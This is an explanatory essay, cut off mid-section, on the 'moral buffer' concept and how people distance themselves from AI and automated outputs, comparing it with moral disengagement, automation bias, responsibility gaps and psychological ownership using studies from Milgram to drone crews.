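# The moral buffer: psychological distance between people and AI outputs they did not write

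## What a moral buffer is

A moral buffer is an artifact or process, such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves morally from their own actions. The engineer Mary Cummings described it in the 2000s, in papers about software for controlling weapons and for judging when hospital treatment has become futile. She worried that people who act through such software may come to feel that the software acted instead of them. Many more people now use software that does part of their job. They ask an AI system for a report or a program, read the result and pass it on, sometimes feeling that it isn't really theirs. Whether that feeling is a moral buffer, and whether it does any harm, depends on several separate claims.

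### An example, and the terms it needs

Suppose an analyst has to brief her director on flood insurance. She asks an AI system to write the briefing and gets four pages with twelve references. She reads the briefing, follows the reasoning and could defend it in a meeting. She looks up three of the references, finds that they exist and support the text, and sends the briefing under her own name. A week later the director asks for a copy of one of the other nine articles, and it turns out not to exist.

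Someone who writes a briefing herself normally also understands it, has looked at its sources, feels that it is hers and expects to answer for it, so there is little reason to ask about each of these things separately. In the analyst's case, some of these things are true and others are not.

The AI system wrote the briefing, which makes it a *generated output*, meaning text, code or another product that an AI system makes at a user's request. The analyst's part was *delegation*, which means she handed the task to a machine and kept the benefit of the result, much as she might have with a junior colleague.

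She understands the briefing, which is easy to mistake for having checked it. She can follow an argument that rests on a source that doesn't exist, because she only needs to grasp what the source supposedly found. *Validation* means checking an output before using it, by reading it, testing it or verifying its sources, and it can be more or less thorough. If exactly one of the twelve references was invented and she chose the three she looked up at random, she had a three in four chance of missing it. She would have had to look up nine to cut that to one in four.

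*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not it legally is. The story so far leaves open whether she feels this about the briefing. Her name at the top is an *authorship claim*, which means she presents herself to others as the one who made the work. People can make that claim without feeling ownership, and perhaps they can also come to feel ownership with little effort. *It's OK Because* (2026), a catalogue of 23 justifications that students gave for using AI in their writing, includes the view that a text that "sounds like" the student is as good as one the student wrote.

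Answering for the work covers three things. *Accountability* is being required to explain and justify one's conduct to others, and the analyst faces it when the director calls. *Felt responsibility* is her own sense of being answerable for the outcome, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Moral responsibility* is being a fit target of praise or blame, whether or not one feels responsible. While explaining her work to the director, she could privately believe that the AI system was at fault and still deserve all the blame. She might not deserve as much praise if the work had gone well. A paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, summarised by the University of Oxford (2023), argues that users of language models cannot take full credit for good results.

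*Psychological distance* is how remote a person feels from an action, its product or its consequences. A *moral cost* is the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as having done wrong. A moral buffer, in Cummings's sense, creates the distance and so lowers the moral cost. The analyst can tell her director, and herself, that "the AI made it up", which she could not say if she had typed the false reference herself.

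None of this shows that a moral buffer affected her conduct. She may have stopped at three references because it was nearly six o'clock. The buffer explains her conduct only if she would have checked more, or felt worse about the error, had she written the briefing herself. That comparison is difficult because someone who writes a briefing from sources has usually looked at them along the way, and so has done much of the validation while writing. Someone who generates a text has to validate it afterwards, as a separate and rather tedious job, and may do less of it without having any particular moral attitude to the text.

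### Cummings's account

Cummings first described the moral buffer in work on weapons. Her article *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) discusses weapons that fly by satellite navigation and control algorithms and need a person only when the goal changes. It also discusses swarms of these weapons, which move people even further from the decisions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) extends the argument to decision support systems, software that presents information or recommends a course of action to a person who then decides.

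Cummings begins with accidents. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, but it was climbing away, and their display did not show its rate of climb. During the Iraq war, operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and the system shot down two allied aircraft. Cummings thinks these cases involve a problem beyond poor usability, which is that automation can weaken operators' sense that the decision is theirs. Her account has four overlapping parts, though she doesn't number them.

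The first is remoteness, which Cummings illustrates mainly with cruise missiles. Crews can launch them from more than a thousand miles away and redirect them in flight within minutes. She also includes emotional distance, following Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who held that screens, thermal sights and similar devices make killing easier because they come between the killer and the victim. She accepts that police officers and doctors need some emotional distance to do their jobs, and she distinguishes distance that protects a person or a team from distance that technology creates to make killing more palatable.

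Users also tend to treat the computer as an agent. According to research that Cummings cites, this happens most readily when a system does a lot on its own and gives its operator little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask of their flight management computers, "What is it doing?" In one interview study, 29 male computer science students, who presumably understood computers better than most people, still tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Users who see the computer as an agent can shift blame to it. Cummings suggests that a related effect from group work may also apply. People feel less responsible for a task when they share it, and they may psychologically treat an interface as another member of the group. She says that this last point needs much more research.

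A system that is usually right also gains authority, and people begin to defer to it. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, but Cummings focuses on the moral side of this deference. People who follow a legitimate authority can see themselves as carrying out its decision rather than making their own.

As a result, accountability shifts to the machine. In the terms given above, this is mainly a shift in felt responsibility. A hospital or a navy can still demand an explanation from the operator, so his accountability in the strict sense may be unchanged. Cummings tends to use "accountability" for both, but the difference affects what evidence would support her. Evidence that operators *feel* less answerable would bear directly on the buffer, unlike evidence about who gets disciplined afterwards.

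She also distinguishes the buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their self-censure. A buffer is an artifact or procedure through which disengagement can happen.

Cummings illustrates the moral buffer with APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a quantitative tool that hospitals use to estimate when an illness has reached the stage at which treatment would be futile. Its predictions are good for groups of patients but much less so for individuals. A doctor deciding whether to withdraw life support must therefore judge whether "patients like this one rarely recover" justifies "we should stop treating this patient", which the tool does not calculate. Cummings imagines a clinician who skips this judgment by saying that "the computer did" it. The moral burden then seems to move from the person to the machine, although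 the machine has only supplied a prognosis.

APACHE's designers foresaw something like this. They recommended using it only for consultation and warned against a closed loop, in which the output leads to action with no real human decision in between. Cummings argues that the loop can close without anyone changing the software. As the recommendations keep proving accurate, overworked staff rely on them more, and guidance becomes a rule of thumb and eventually the default. The same could happen to the analyst, who may start to find checking three references excessive after fifty briefings without a bad one.

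This is plausible, but Cummings writes it in the conditional. She reports no clinician who said the words, and no measurement of how responsible clinicians felt with and without the tool. A doctor who gives heavy weight to a well-tested prognosis may also simply be deciding well. Agreeing with the score most of the time would not establish a buffer, because one would have to show that the score relieved the doctor of the sense of having decided.

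The other example is a tool for planning military missions. Its user has weapons worth millions of dollars at his disposal, along with the schedules of ships, aircraft and troops. The designers made the help feature a happy cartoon dog. Cummings argues that such a cheerful graphic may add to the planner's detachment, because he is planning certain death through an innocuous medium. She considers the objection that a friendly interface relieves the stress of the job, but answers that making the task seem more fun is the wrong way to relieve it.

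The dog is a harder case for Cummings than APACHE is. It makes no recommendations for planners to defer to, and it adds no physical distance between the planner and the target. If it works as a buffer, it does so only through its tone. That stretches the concept a long way, because almost anything that makes grim work more bearable, such as a comfortable chair, could then count. Cummings reports no comparison between planners with and without the dog, so we can't tell whether it changed anyone's planning.

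### The evidence on distance

Cummings offers examples and analogies, but she ran no experiment on buffering. The firmest numbers in her paper come from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told participants, who played "teachers", to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, whenever he made a mistake. The learner was working with Milgram and received no shocks. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight and 35% when he was remote.

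The first of these figures belongs to a different condition. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed the counts from Milgram's handwritten data sheets. Four of his conditions varied how near the learner was, with forty participants in each:

| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 | 35% |
| Next room, cries audible | 25 | 37.5% |
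| Same room as the teacher | 16 | 60% |
| Same room, teacher holds his hand to the shock plate | 12 | 70% |

When the learner was merely in sight, 60% refused. The 70% figure comes from the condition in which the teacher had to hold the learner's hand in place, which added physical force as well as reducing the distance. The relevant gap is therefore 25 percentage points, not the 35 that Cummings gives. With groups of forty, the usual 95% interval around a 25-point gap runs from about 4 to about 46, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Hearing screams through the wall made a difference of only one person in forty, so the learner's presence in the room seems to be what mattered.

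The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024), points out that Milgram ran separate experiments at different times and compared them afterwards, so something other than distance may explain the differences. Milgram himself had several explanations, two of which Cummings reports: the participants lacked cues that would have stirred their empathy, and they could easily put an unseen man out of mind. Milgram also noticed that putting the learner in the next room leaves the teacher and the experimenter alone together, which may draw them into a kind of alliance.

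Cummings got a number wrong, but her claim about Milgram holds up. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and estimated the influence of each feature while holding the others constant. Teachers who were closer to the learner obeyed less (p = .001).

The same synthesis contains a result that she does not mention and that may suit her argument better. In one condition, the participant only read out the word pairs while another "teacher", who was working with Milgram, gave the shocks. The learner was exactly as far away as in the ordinary version with audible cries, but 37 of 40 participants carried on to the end, compared with 25 of 40 when participants gave the shocks themselves. Having someone else give the shocks seems closer to the position of a person who approves a machine's work than great physical distance does. However, this was a single condition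 with forty people, and the fellow teachers went along with the procedure, which may have put pressure on the participants.

Other results from Milgram's experiments fit Cummings's account less well. Milgram's participants were responding to an experimenter who told them to go on. When he let them choose the voltage, 1 in 40 went to the maximum, and when he left the room and could only be reached by telephone, 9 in 40 did. A prognosis on a screen is not an order, and nobody told the analyst to stop at three references. If participants obeyed mainly because they were directly ordered to, the experiments are weak evidence about software that only recommends. Legitimacy also matters for Cummings's point about authority, but Haslam and colleagues found slightly *more* obedience to a peer than to a scientist after allowing for other factors, a result they suspect is unreliable. They add that many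 participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that the experimenter often departed from his script.

In his 1995 book *On Killing*, Grossman drew on historical studies and the accounts of former combatants. He reported significant numbers of refusals to kill at close quarters and virtually none from soldiers who fired from far away. Cummings reproduces a graph from the book in which resistance to killing falls steadily from hand-to-hand combat through knife, bayonet, pistol, grenade and rifle to the bomber and the artillery piece. The axes run from "close" to "far" and from "low" to "high", without units, so the graph illustrates a thesis rather than plotting measurements.

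Even if Grossman is right about the refusals, bomber crews differ from infantrymen in more than range. They work in teams under a detailed plan, and they usually cannot see whom they hit. In the wars Grossman studied, distance and not seeing the victims occurred together, so it is impossible to say which one lowered the resistance to killing. Armed drones later separated the two by letting distant operators see the people they hit.

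### What drone crews report

The crew of an armed drone may sit on another continent, further from the target than any bomber crew, but they watch it in high-definition video, often for weeks. If physical remoteness numbs people, drone crews should be the most numb of all, but if numbness depends on how little a person sees, they should be far from numb.

Many drone crew members report that video makes them more involved with the people they watch. For *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) spent eight months on field research with British Reaper crews and interviewed 72 members of the Reaper community. One pilot described learning when a man ate, drove to the mosque and played with his children. The pilot also described staying overhead after the strike to see the family receive the body. Crews had refused shots because civilians might die. Sometimes this meant watching friendly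 soldiers under fire whom they could not help. Lee takes post-traumatic stress among drone operators as a sign of moral engagement.

American crews have given similar accounts. Jevglevskaja and Galliott (2019), in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, collected first-hand testimony and reviewed a study by Joseph Campo, an Air Force colonel. Campo interviewed 111 Predator and Reaper crew members from 13 squadrons, and none thought the work was comparable to a video game. He also recorded 22 cases in which a crew had orders to strike, felt that something was wrong, looked further and advised against the strike. One operator called the attachment that grows out of long observation "cognitive combat intimacy".

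Not all of the testimony supports this. Some operators said that they compartmentalised the job. One felt no attachment to the enemy and spoke of executing a duty, while another was almost ashamed of the thrill he had felt before firing. One account describes a strike that killed a driver along with his truck in the style of a supermarket advertisement. Campo found that crew members with nearly identical backgrounds reacted differently to very similar events, and that the same person could be elated on the day of one strike and sad on the day of the next. Jevglevskaja and Galliott conclude that generalising in either direction is a mistake, and this evidence seems to support them. Few operators have spoken publicly, security rules limit what they may say, and no comparable body of data exists on pilots of manned aircraft or on snipers.

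Most of this concerns emotion, whereas the buffer is a claim about responsibility. A person can be distressed by a death and still think somebody else caused it. The most relevant study is by Madeleine Rauch and Shahzad Ansari, who read the private diaries of 43 US Air Force personnel in the drone programme. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021), the diarists were deeply ambivalent about waging war from afar, and the researchers "did not observe any denials of responsibility" as a way of easing bad feelings. Some coped by concentrating on the job or on the values of soldiering. Fourteen left after finding that no way of coping worked. People who keep diaries may well be more reflective than their colleagues, so the study doesn't prove that the others felt the same. But nobody had asked the diarists to write, which makes it less likely that they shaped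 their accounts for an interviewer.

So physical distance is a poor guide to psychological distance, at least where technology shows people the consequences of their actions. That counts against the first part of Cummings's account as she states it. It hardly affects the other parts, because a Predator or Reaper drone gives its crew no recommendations, and so the crew has no machine to blame. Operators say these drones need human guidance at every step.

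### From weapons to briefings

Cummings wrote about systems "that \[have\] the ability to harm people". Her cases are weapons and medical devices, and she also mentions emergency response. Generated code that runs an infusion pump would fit that description, but a briefing on flood insurance would not, except through a long chain of consequences. Applying the term to generated text and code in general is a later extension that should not be credited to her. It is unclear who made that extension, and a limited search found no author who uses "moral buffer" this way.

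Others have described the idea in different terms. Turkovic (2025), in *The AI isn't going to be on call at 2 AM*, claims that in software teams that generate code with AI, nobody feels responsible for the result. The programmer Johanna Larsson describes her own case in more detail in jola.dev's *A computer can never be held accountable*. She noticed herself introducing work with phrases such as "here's some research Claude did". At first she put this down to modesty, since she had made little effort and was a bit ashamed to take credit. Then she realised that she was also protecting herself in case the code was wrong. She could read every line and still not feel that it came from her. Larsson now rejects this excuse, which she compares to making toast and saying that the toaster did it.

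Her account is one person's recollection. "Claude wrote this" may be an attempt to shed blame, but it is also true and useful for a colleague to know, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether she was avoiding blame or informing her colleague. She also does not report that she checked the code less carefully as a result.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) uses a similar term, "social buffer", for the effect of AI assistance on how other people judge the sender of a message. In its two studies, readers drew weaker conclusions about the sender's moral character when a label said that AI had helped with the message, so warm messages improved their view of the sender less and cold ones harmed it less. This is only indirectly relevant to the moral buffer. If others do blame the user less, then one source of moral discomfort, being seen to have done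 wrong, is reduced whether or not the user feels any distance from the text.

Cummings's account carries over to the analyst only in part. The tendency to treat the computer as an agent carries over easily, and probably gets stronger when the computer writes fluent prose; Larsson remarks on how hard it is to avoid saying that a language model "misunderstood" something. Authority carries over to the extent that users come to trust the system. Remoteness from the people affected hardly carries over. The analyst never meets the households whose insurance depends on her director's decision, but she wouldn't have met them if she had written every word herself, so her distance from the consequences is the same in both cases. If generating the briefing added any distance, it must be between her and the product.

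This is why the extended argument starts from psychological ownership, a concept Cummings's paper does not use. The argument connects how a text was produced to how its user behaves through two intermediate steps, and it depends on all three links. If each link were a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in psychology, and there were no other route, the correlation between generating a text and behaving worse with it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 0.03. Few studies could detect that. There may be other routes, such as lack of time, and then conduct could get worse for reasons unrelated to a buffer. The argument also does not address whether the user really is less to blame, which is a separate question about moral responsibility.

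The premises are these:

1. **Not writing an output weakens ownership of it.** The analyst feels that the briefing is less hers than one she had written would be, even if she understands both equally well.

2. **Weaker ownership weakens felt responsibility.** Because the briefing feels less hers, she feels less answerable for the invented reference. An experiment in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people whose essays an AI had largely generated were less willing to take responsibility for several kinds of criticism. That fits the premise without isolating ownership as the cause.

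3. **Weaker felt responsibility worsens conduct.** Because she feels less answerable, she looks up three references when she would otherwise have looked up more, or she sends a briefing that she would otherwise have held back.

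## How it differs from moral disengagement, automation bias and the responsibility gap

A moral buffer may explain why the analyst checked only three of her twelve references. She may also have trusted the AI system too much, tried less hard because it was sharing the work, or made the kind of excuse people made long before computers. Psychologists have names for all of these, and two further concepts cover cases in which nobody deserves the blame and cases in which the wrong person gets it. Evidence for any of these alternatives is easy to mistake for evidence of a moral buffer.

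### Moral disengagement

Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, set out to explain how considerate people come to do cruel things. People usually hold back from what they think is wrong because they expect to condemn themselves for it. They can prevent this self-condemnation through moral disengagement, in which they keep their moral standards but don't apply them to what they are doing.

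Bandura lists eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. People can give harmful conduct a worthy purpose, give it a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They can ignore or play down the harm, treat the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happened. The other two, displacement and diffusion of responsibility, make the person's own part in the act seem smaller without making the act itself seem less bad.

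In displacement, people see what they do as somebody else's decision. Milgram made this easy by telling his participants that he took full responsibility. Bandura thinks real authorities seldom say anything so incriminating, and prefer to hint at what they want and avoid finding out how it was done. Their subordinates don't disown all responsibility either, since people who did would work only when told to. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, the lecture that Cummings cites, Bandura (2002) therefore separates a sense of duty to one's superiors from answerability for the effects of one's actions. The best functionaries have a strong sense of duty and feel no responsibility for the harm they cause. This makes felt responsibility hard to measure by questionnaire, because an employee could truthfully say that she takes responsibility for her work and feel none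 for what it does to people.

Diffusion spreads responsibility over many people until nobody feels much of it. This can happen when people divide up the labour, or when they decide or act as a group. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants could punish a team for poor performance with electric shocks, which the team never received. Participants punished more harshly when a group set the level jointly than when each person set it alone. Bandura also describes a prison guard who said he "never pulled the trigger" at the 126 executions where he strapped the prisoners' legs to the chair.

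Cummings calls moral buffers "conduits" for disengagement. In the guard's case, the procedure of splitting an execution into small jobs can be the buffer, and the guard's excuse is the disengagement it makes possible. Software could be a conduit for displacement if users treat it as an authority, for diffusion if they treat it as a colleague, and for disregard of consequences if it hides them. Her paper doesn't always separate buffers from disengagement this cleanly. She calls the military term "distant punishment" a euphemistic form of moral buffering, although a phrase isn't really an interface and Bandura already lists euphemism as a mechanism of disengagement.

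Still, moral disengagement and the moral buffer can each occur without the other. Frank Terpil, an American arms dealer, felt no qualms about supplying torture equipment to Idi Amin, and told an interviewer that the people who sold napalm for Dow Chemical probably felt no more responsible than he did. As Bandura points out, this is disengagement by comparison, and it required no tool. Conversely, a doctor might rightly end a hopeless treatment and tell herself that the APACHE score decided. She has done nothing reprehensible, so she has nothing to disengage from in Bandura's sense, but the score has still put some distance between her and the decision.

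Displacement also fits generated text less well than it fits weapons. A soldier who says "I was following orders" blames a superior, but the analyst gave the machine its instructions herself. Her position is closer to that of a superior who avoids knowing too much, like the American secretary of state who, according to Bandura, told an adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, "Just tell me what I need to know." That comparison is fair only if she suspected that something was wrong. The usual measures would probably miss her case. The four displacement items in the *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale* cover such things as whether people deserve blame when friends pressure them into misbehaving. She could disagree with all four and still feel that the false reference was the machine's fault.

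Bandura cites a 1970 study in which even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who could not see the harm they caused. This is a problem for the last premise of the extended argument, that people behave worse when they feel less responsible. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, making the analyst feel fully responsible might not change much, because she never sees the households her briefing affects.

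### Automation bias

Automation bias is an error of judgment, and people can make it without excusing their conduct. The standard definition, from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, covers errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*). People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong cue and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no cue, as when a pilot on autopilot misses a drift in altitude that his instruments show.

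These errors can be very common. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these pilots did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Cummings reports another experiment, in which 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission even though they could have verified the advice.

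Automation bias requires that the person could have checked the output. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing contradicts it is unlucky rather than biased. Jovchevski and colleagues also require that someone in that role could have recognised the contrary evidence with proper effort, and they exclude evidence that an unreasonable workload makes inaccessible. The analyst could have found out about the missing article with a quick search, so she probably counts as biased unless her deadline was impossible.

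Her bias would be what they call weak automation bias, in which people don't look for contrary evidence. In one of their examples, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation with computer support. When the advice was wrong, errors of commission in the simpler scenarios rose by 65.8% compared with no support, partly because the students looked at less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. In strong automation bias, people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway.

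The evidence for the strong kind is harder to interpret. In one study, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance, and in 67 of them the expert dropped their own view for a conflicting one from the AI. The expert had been right in 38 of these cases, about 7% of all the estimates, and Jovchevski and colleagues count those as automation bias. In the other 29, the change was an improvement. The label therefore depends on the outcome, since the experts presumably couldn't tell at the time which changes were mistakes. An imaginary case in the same article is more convincing. A loan officer knows that a scoring system's data include too few applicants with gig-economy incomes, yet he follows its score against his own view of such an applicant. He had a good reason to discount the score before anyone knew the outcome.

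None of these studies shows that anyone felt less responsible. The pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may have felt responsible for the aircraft throughout, and may blame himself for years. That would be automation bias without a moral buffer. The two probably affect each other. Cummings cites an experiment in which participants who had to justify their performance in a flight simulation made fewer errors of both kinds. But having to justify themselves might make people more careful without making them feel more responsible for the decision.

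A moral buffer can also exist without excessive trust in the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable for predicting behavior. They preferred to use the tools anyway because doing so lowered the personal and professional risks of their decisions. The tools were moral buffers if they also made those decisions weigh less on their users' consciences, but not if they only protected careers.

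### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

How responsible the analyst feels and how carefully she checks do not settle whether she deserves the blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that nobody deserves the blame for the actions of some machines.

Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, unless the candle explodes, in which case the manufacturer is. A manual cannot reliably describe what a machine will do if the machine keeps learning while in use. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive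 on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not prevent all such failures, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A responsibility gap exists where nobody had enough control over what the machine did to be held responsible for it.

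This is a claim about justice, and people's feelings are not evidence for or against it. Another of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then injures a small child. The parents who switched it on may feel terribly guilty. If Matthias is right, they may feel responsible for an injury that nobody is responsible for, in which case there is a responsibility gap but no moral buffer.

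The analyst is more likely to have a moral buffer without a responsibility gap. Matthias remarks in a footnote that a human expert could verify each diagnosis made by lung cancer software and take responsibility for it. He rejects this solution because the software is for places that have no such expert. The analyst's office does have someone who can check the briefing, and she could have looked up the other nine references. She didn't lack control over whether to send the false reference just because she hadn't written it.

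In practice, people often find somebody to blame, although Matthias worried that there would be nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for cases in which people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash, and the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

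One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when it was actually draining away through a stuck valve. They had no direct display of the water level and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers still blamed "human error", which, Elish notes, generally means the operator's error and not the designer's. Nothing in her account suggests that the operators felt detached from what they were doing, so this is a crumple zone without a buffer. The analyst may have a buffer without a crumple zone, since she had real control over the briefing and could fairly be blamed for it. That would change if her employer allowed only ten minutes for each briefing and insisted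 on her signature.

A crumple zone is nearly the reverse of a buffer. With a buffer, a person shifts responsibility from herself to the machine in her own mind, whereas in a crumple zone other people shift it from the machine and its makers to her. Both can occur in a single event, because she can feel less responsible for an outcome even as others blame her for it.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 may be an example of both a moral buffer and a moral crumple zone. A self-driving Uber car hit her while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver glancing down just before the crash, perhaps at the car's monitoring screen, though the police thought she had been streaming a television show. If she had come to feel that the car was driving and that the road was no longer her concern, the automation would have been a moral buffer.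 The Tempe police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault, and when Elish wrote, the driver faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter. But the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. To the extent that the driver took the blame for those failures as well as for her own inattention, she was in a moral crumple zone.

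Attributing the driver's inattention to a moral buffer is a guess, because Elish offers no evidence of what the driver felt. A simpler explanation is that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention. Pilots, for example, generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases.

Crumple zones don't form after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, but the technicians who operated it escaped blame. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction. She also notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

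### Social loafing and construal level theory

Social loafing usually means making less effort on a shared task than one would alone. Cummings treats it as a case of diffused responsibility, but effort and felt responsibility can vary independently. Someone who barely sings in a large choir is loafing, though no tool or moral question is involved. A doctor could work late over a patient's records and still feel that the score made the decision. If the analyst left nine references alone because she assumed the AI system had dealt with them, loafing may describe her behavior better than a moral buffer does, provided that people loaf when working with software as they do with colleagues. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, but this doesn't help someone who already works alone with a computer.

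The word "distance" has a technical meaning in construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. They hold that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. *Climate Change From a Distance* quotes their four dimensions of distance: when an event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. An appointment next year is distant in this sense but has nothing to do with moral buffers.

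None of the four dimensions straightforwardly covers "I did not write this". The briefing exists, and the analyst has it in front of her now. Social distance, the "to whom" dimension, comes closest, but *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing* explains it in terms of events happening to people unconnected to oneself, which concerns whom an event affects rather than who wrote a text. One could stretch the dimension by treating the AI system as another person who wrote the text, but that assumes that users see software as an agent, which is one of the things a proponent of a buffer theory has to show. The "whether" dimension does apply to the harm, since the false reference might never have mattered, but it would apply equally if she had typed the reference herself.

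Findings from construal level theory don't necessarily apply to generated outputs. Researchers could test whether authorship works as a fifth dimension of psychological distance. If it does, people should describe a generated text in more abstract terms than one they wrote. The difficulty would be making sure they knew both texts equally well, because people also get vague about things they don't remember.

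The table compares the notions by whom or what they describe and by what would count against them in a given case.

| Notion | Whose state or status | Feeling or fact | What would show it to be absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral buffer | A tool or procedure, through its effect on the user | A fact about the tool that depends on a feeling | Users feel as answerable with it as without it |
| Moral disengagement | The person doing harm | A process that prevents a feeling, self-condemnation | The person condemns the act as he would condemn it in others |
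| Automation bias | The user | A fact about judgment | The user looks for contrary evidence and gives it due weight |
| Responsibility gap | Everyone involved in an outcome | A moral status, whatever anyone feels | Someone had enough knowledge and control to answer for the outcome |
| Moral crumple zone | The operator, in other people's eyes | A fact about blame and control | The operator's share of the blame matches her share of the control |
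| Social loafing | A member of a group | A fact about effort | The person works as hard in the group as alone |
| Distance in construal level theory | The person thinking about an event | A perception | The event seems certain, here and now, and happens to oneself |

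## Feeling that an output is one's own

The extended argument starts from the premise that people feel less ownership of an output they did not write. Researchers can test this fairly directly by having some people write a text and others generate one with AI, then asking each person whose text it is. Most who have tried this found the expected drop in ownership. It is less clear what the drop means, because someone who says a generated text isn't hers may feel distant from it or may just be reporting accurately who wrote it.

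### Three routes to ownership

People can feel psychological ownership of a desk at work that belongs to their employer, as *Development of a Japanese version of the Psychological Ownership Scale* points out. A widely used theory by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks (2003), in *The State of Psychological Ownership*, traces the feeling to three motives: people want to affect their surroundings, to have a sense of who they are, and to have a place of their own. Their definition, as quoted in the review *Psychological ownership* (2015), also covers people who feel this way about only "a piece of that target". The analyst might feel that the question and the recommendation in her briefing are hers, but not the three pages in between.

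According to the theory, people come to feel ownership of a thing by controlling it, getting to know it intimately and investing themselves in it. Writing a briefing normally involves all three, and asking an AI system to write it affects each differently.

The analyst keeps a good deal of control because she chooses the topic, can ask for changes, and decides what goes to the director. But she doesn't choose the sentences. If she accepts the first draft, she has controlled only its topic and whether it gets sent.

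The analyst also gets to know the briefing, though less well than if she had written it. A writer knows what she left out and why she put the paragraphs in that order, which a reader usually has to guess. The analyst could work out some of this by studying the text closely, so a careful reader should feel more ownership than a careless one.

Investment of self falls the most. The analyst has written a short request and spent some time reading the output, whereas a writer would have spent a day or two on the work and probably contributed some of her own ideas. Close reading increases the analyst's investment a little, and heavy revision increases it more.

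On this theory, not writing a text weakens ownership only because writing is the usual way to gain control, knowledge and investment all at once. People can also gain them in other ways. *Exploring the Concept, Antecedents, and Consequences of Environmental Psychological Ownership* mentions research on listeners who put together playlists and came to feel that the streamed music was theirs, though presumably they hadn't composed any of it. The theory therefore predicts that most users of AI systems will feel less ownership, but it allows that some may write nothing and still feel that the result is their own.

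### Asking people whether something is theirs

Researchers usually measure the feeling with a few statements that people rate for agreement. One common scale has four items. A version for computer code includes "This is MY code" and "It is hard for me to think about this code as MINE", which is scored in reverse. The items are deliberately similar so that one careless answer matters less.

Some scales are broader. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) averaged four items on personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. That average may be a reasonable measure of how writers relate to their texts, but it is a problem for the extended argument. Because the ownership score includes responsibility, it can't also serve as evidence that ownership affects responsibility.

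Other researchers ask a single question, such as what percentage of the work belongs to the participant or to whom a text *should* belong. These questions don't quite measure whether something feels like one's own, because people may answer the first by working out who did what and the second by thinking about what is fair.

### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) first named the gap between what users feel about a generated text and what they claim in public, in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. They ran two experiments in 2022 with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is very weak by today's standards.

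In a July 2022 study, 30 people each produced four postcards to a friend, as if from a visit to New York. They wrote one themselves. For the second, they could change up to 30 words of a generated draft; for the third, they picked one of three generated texts; and for the fourth, they had to use the generated text they were given. They then uploaded all four to a blog-style website with an empty field for the author. Afterwards, they moved a slider between "me" and "AI" to show who each postcard should belong to.

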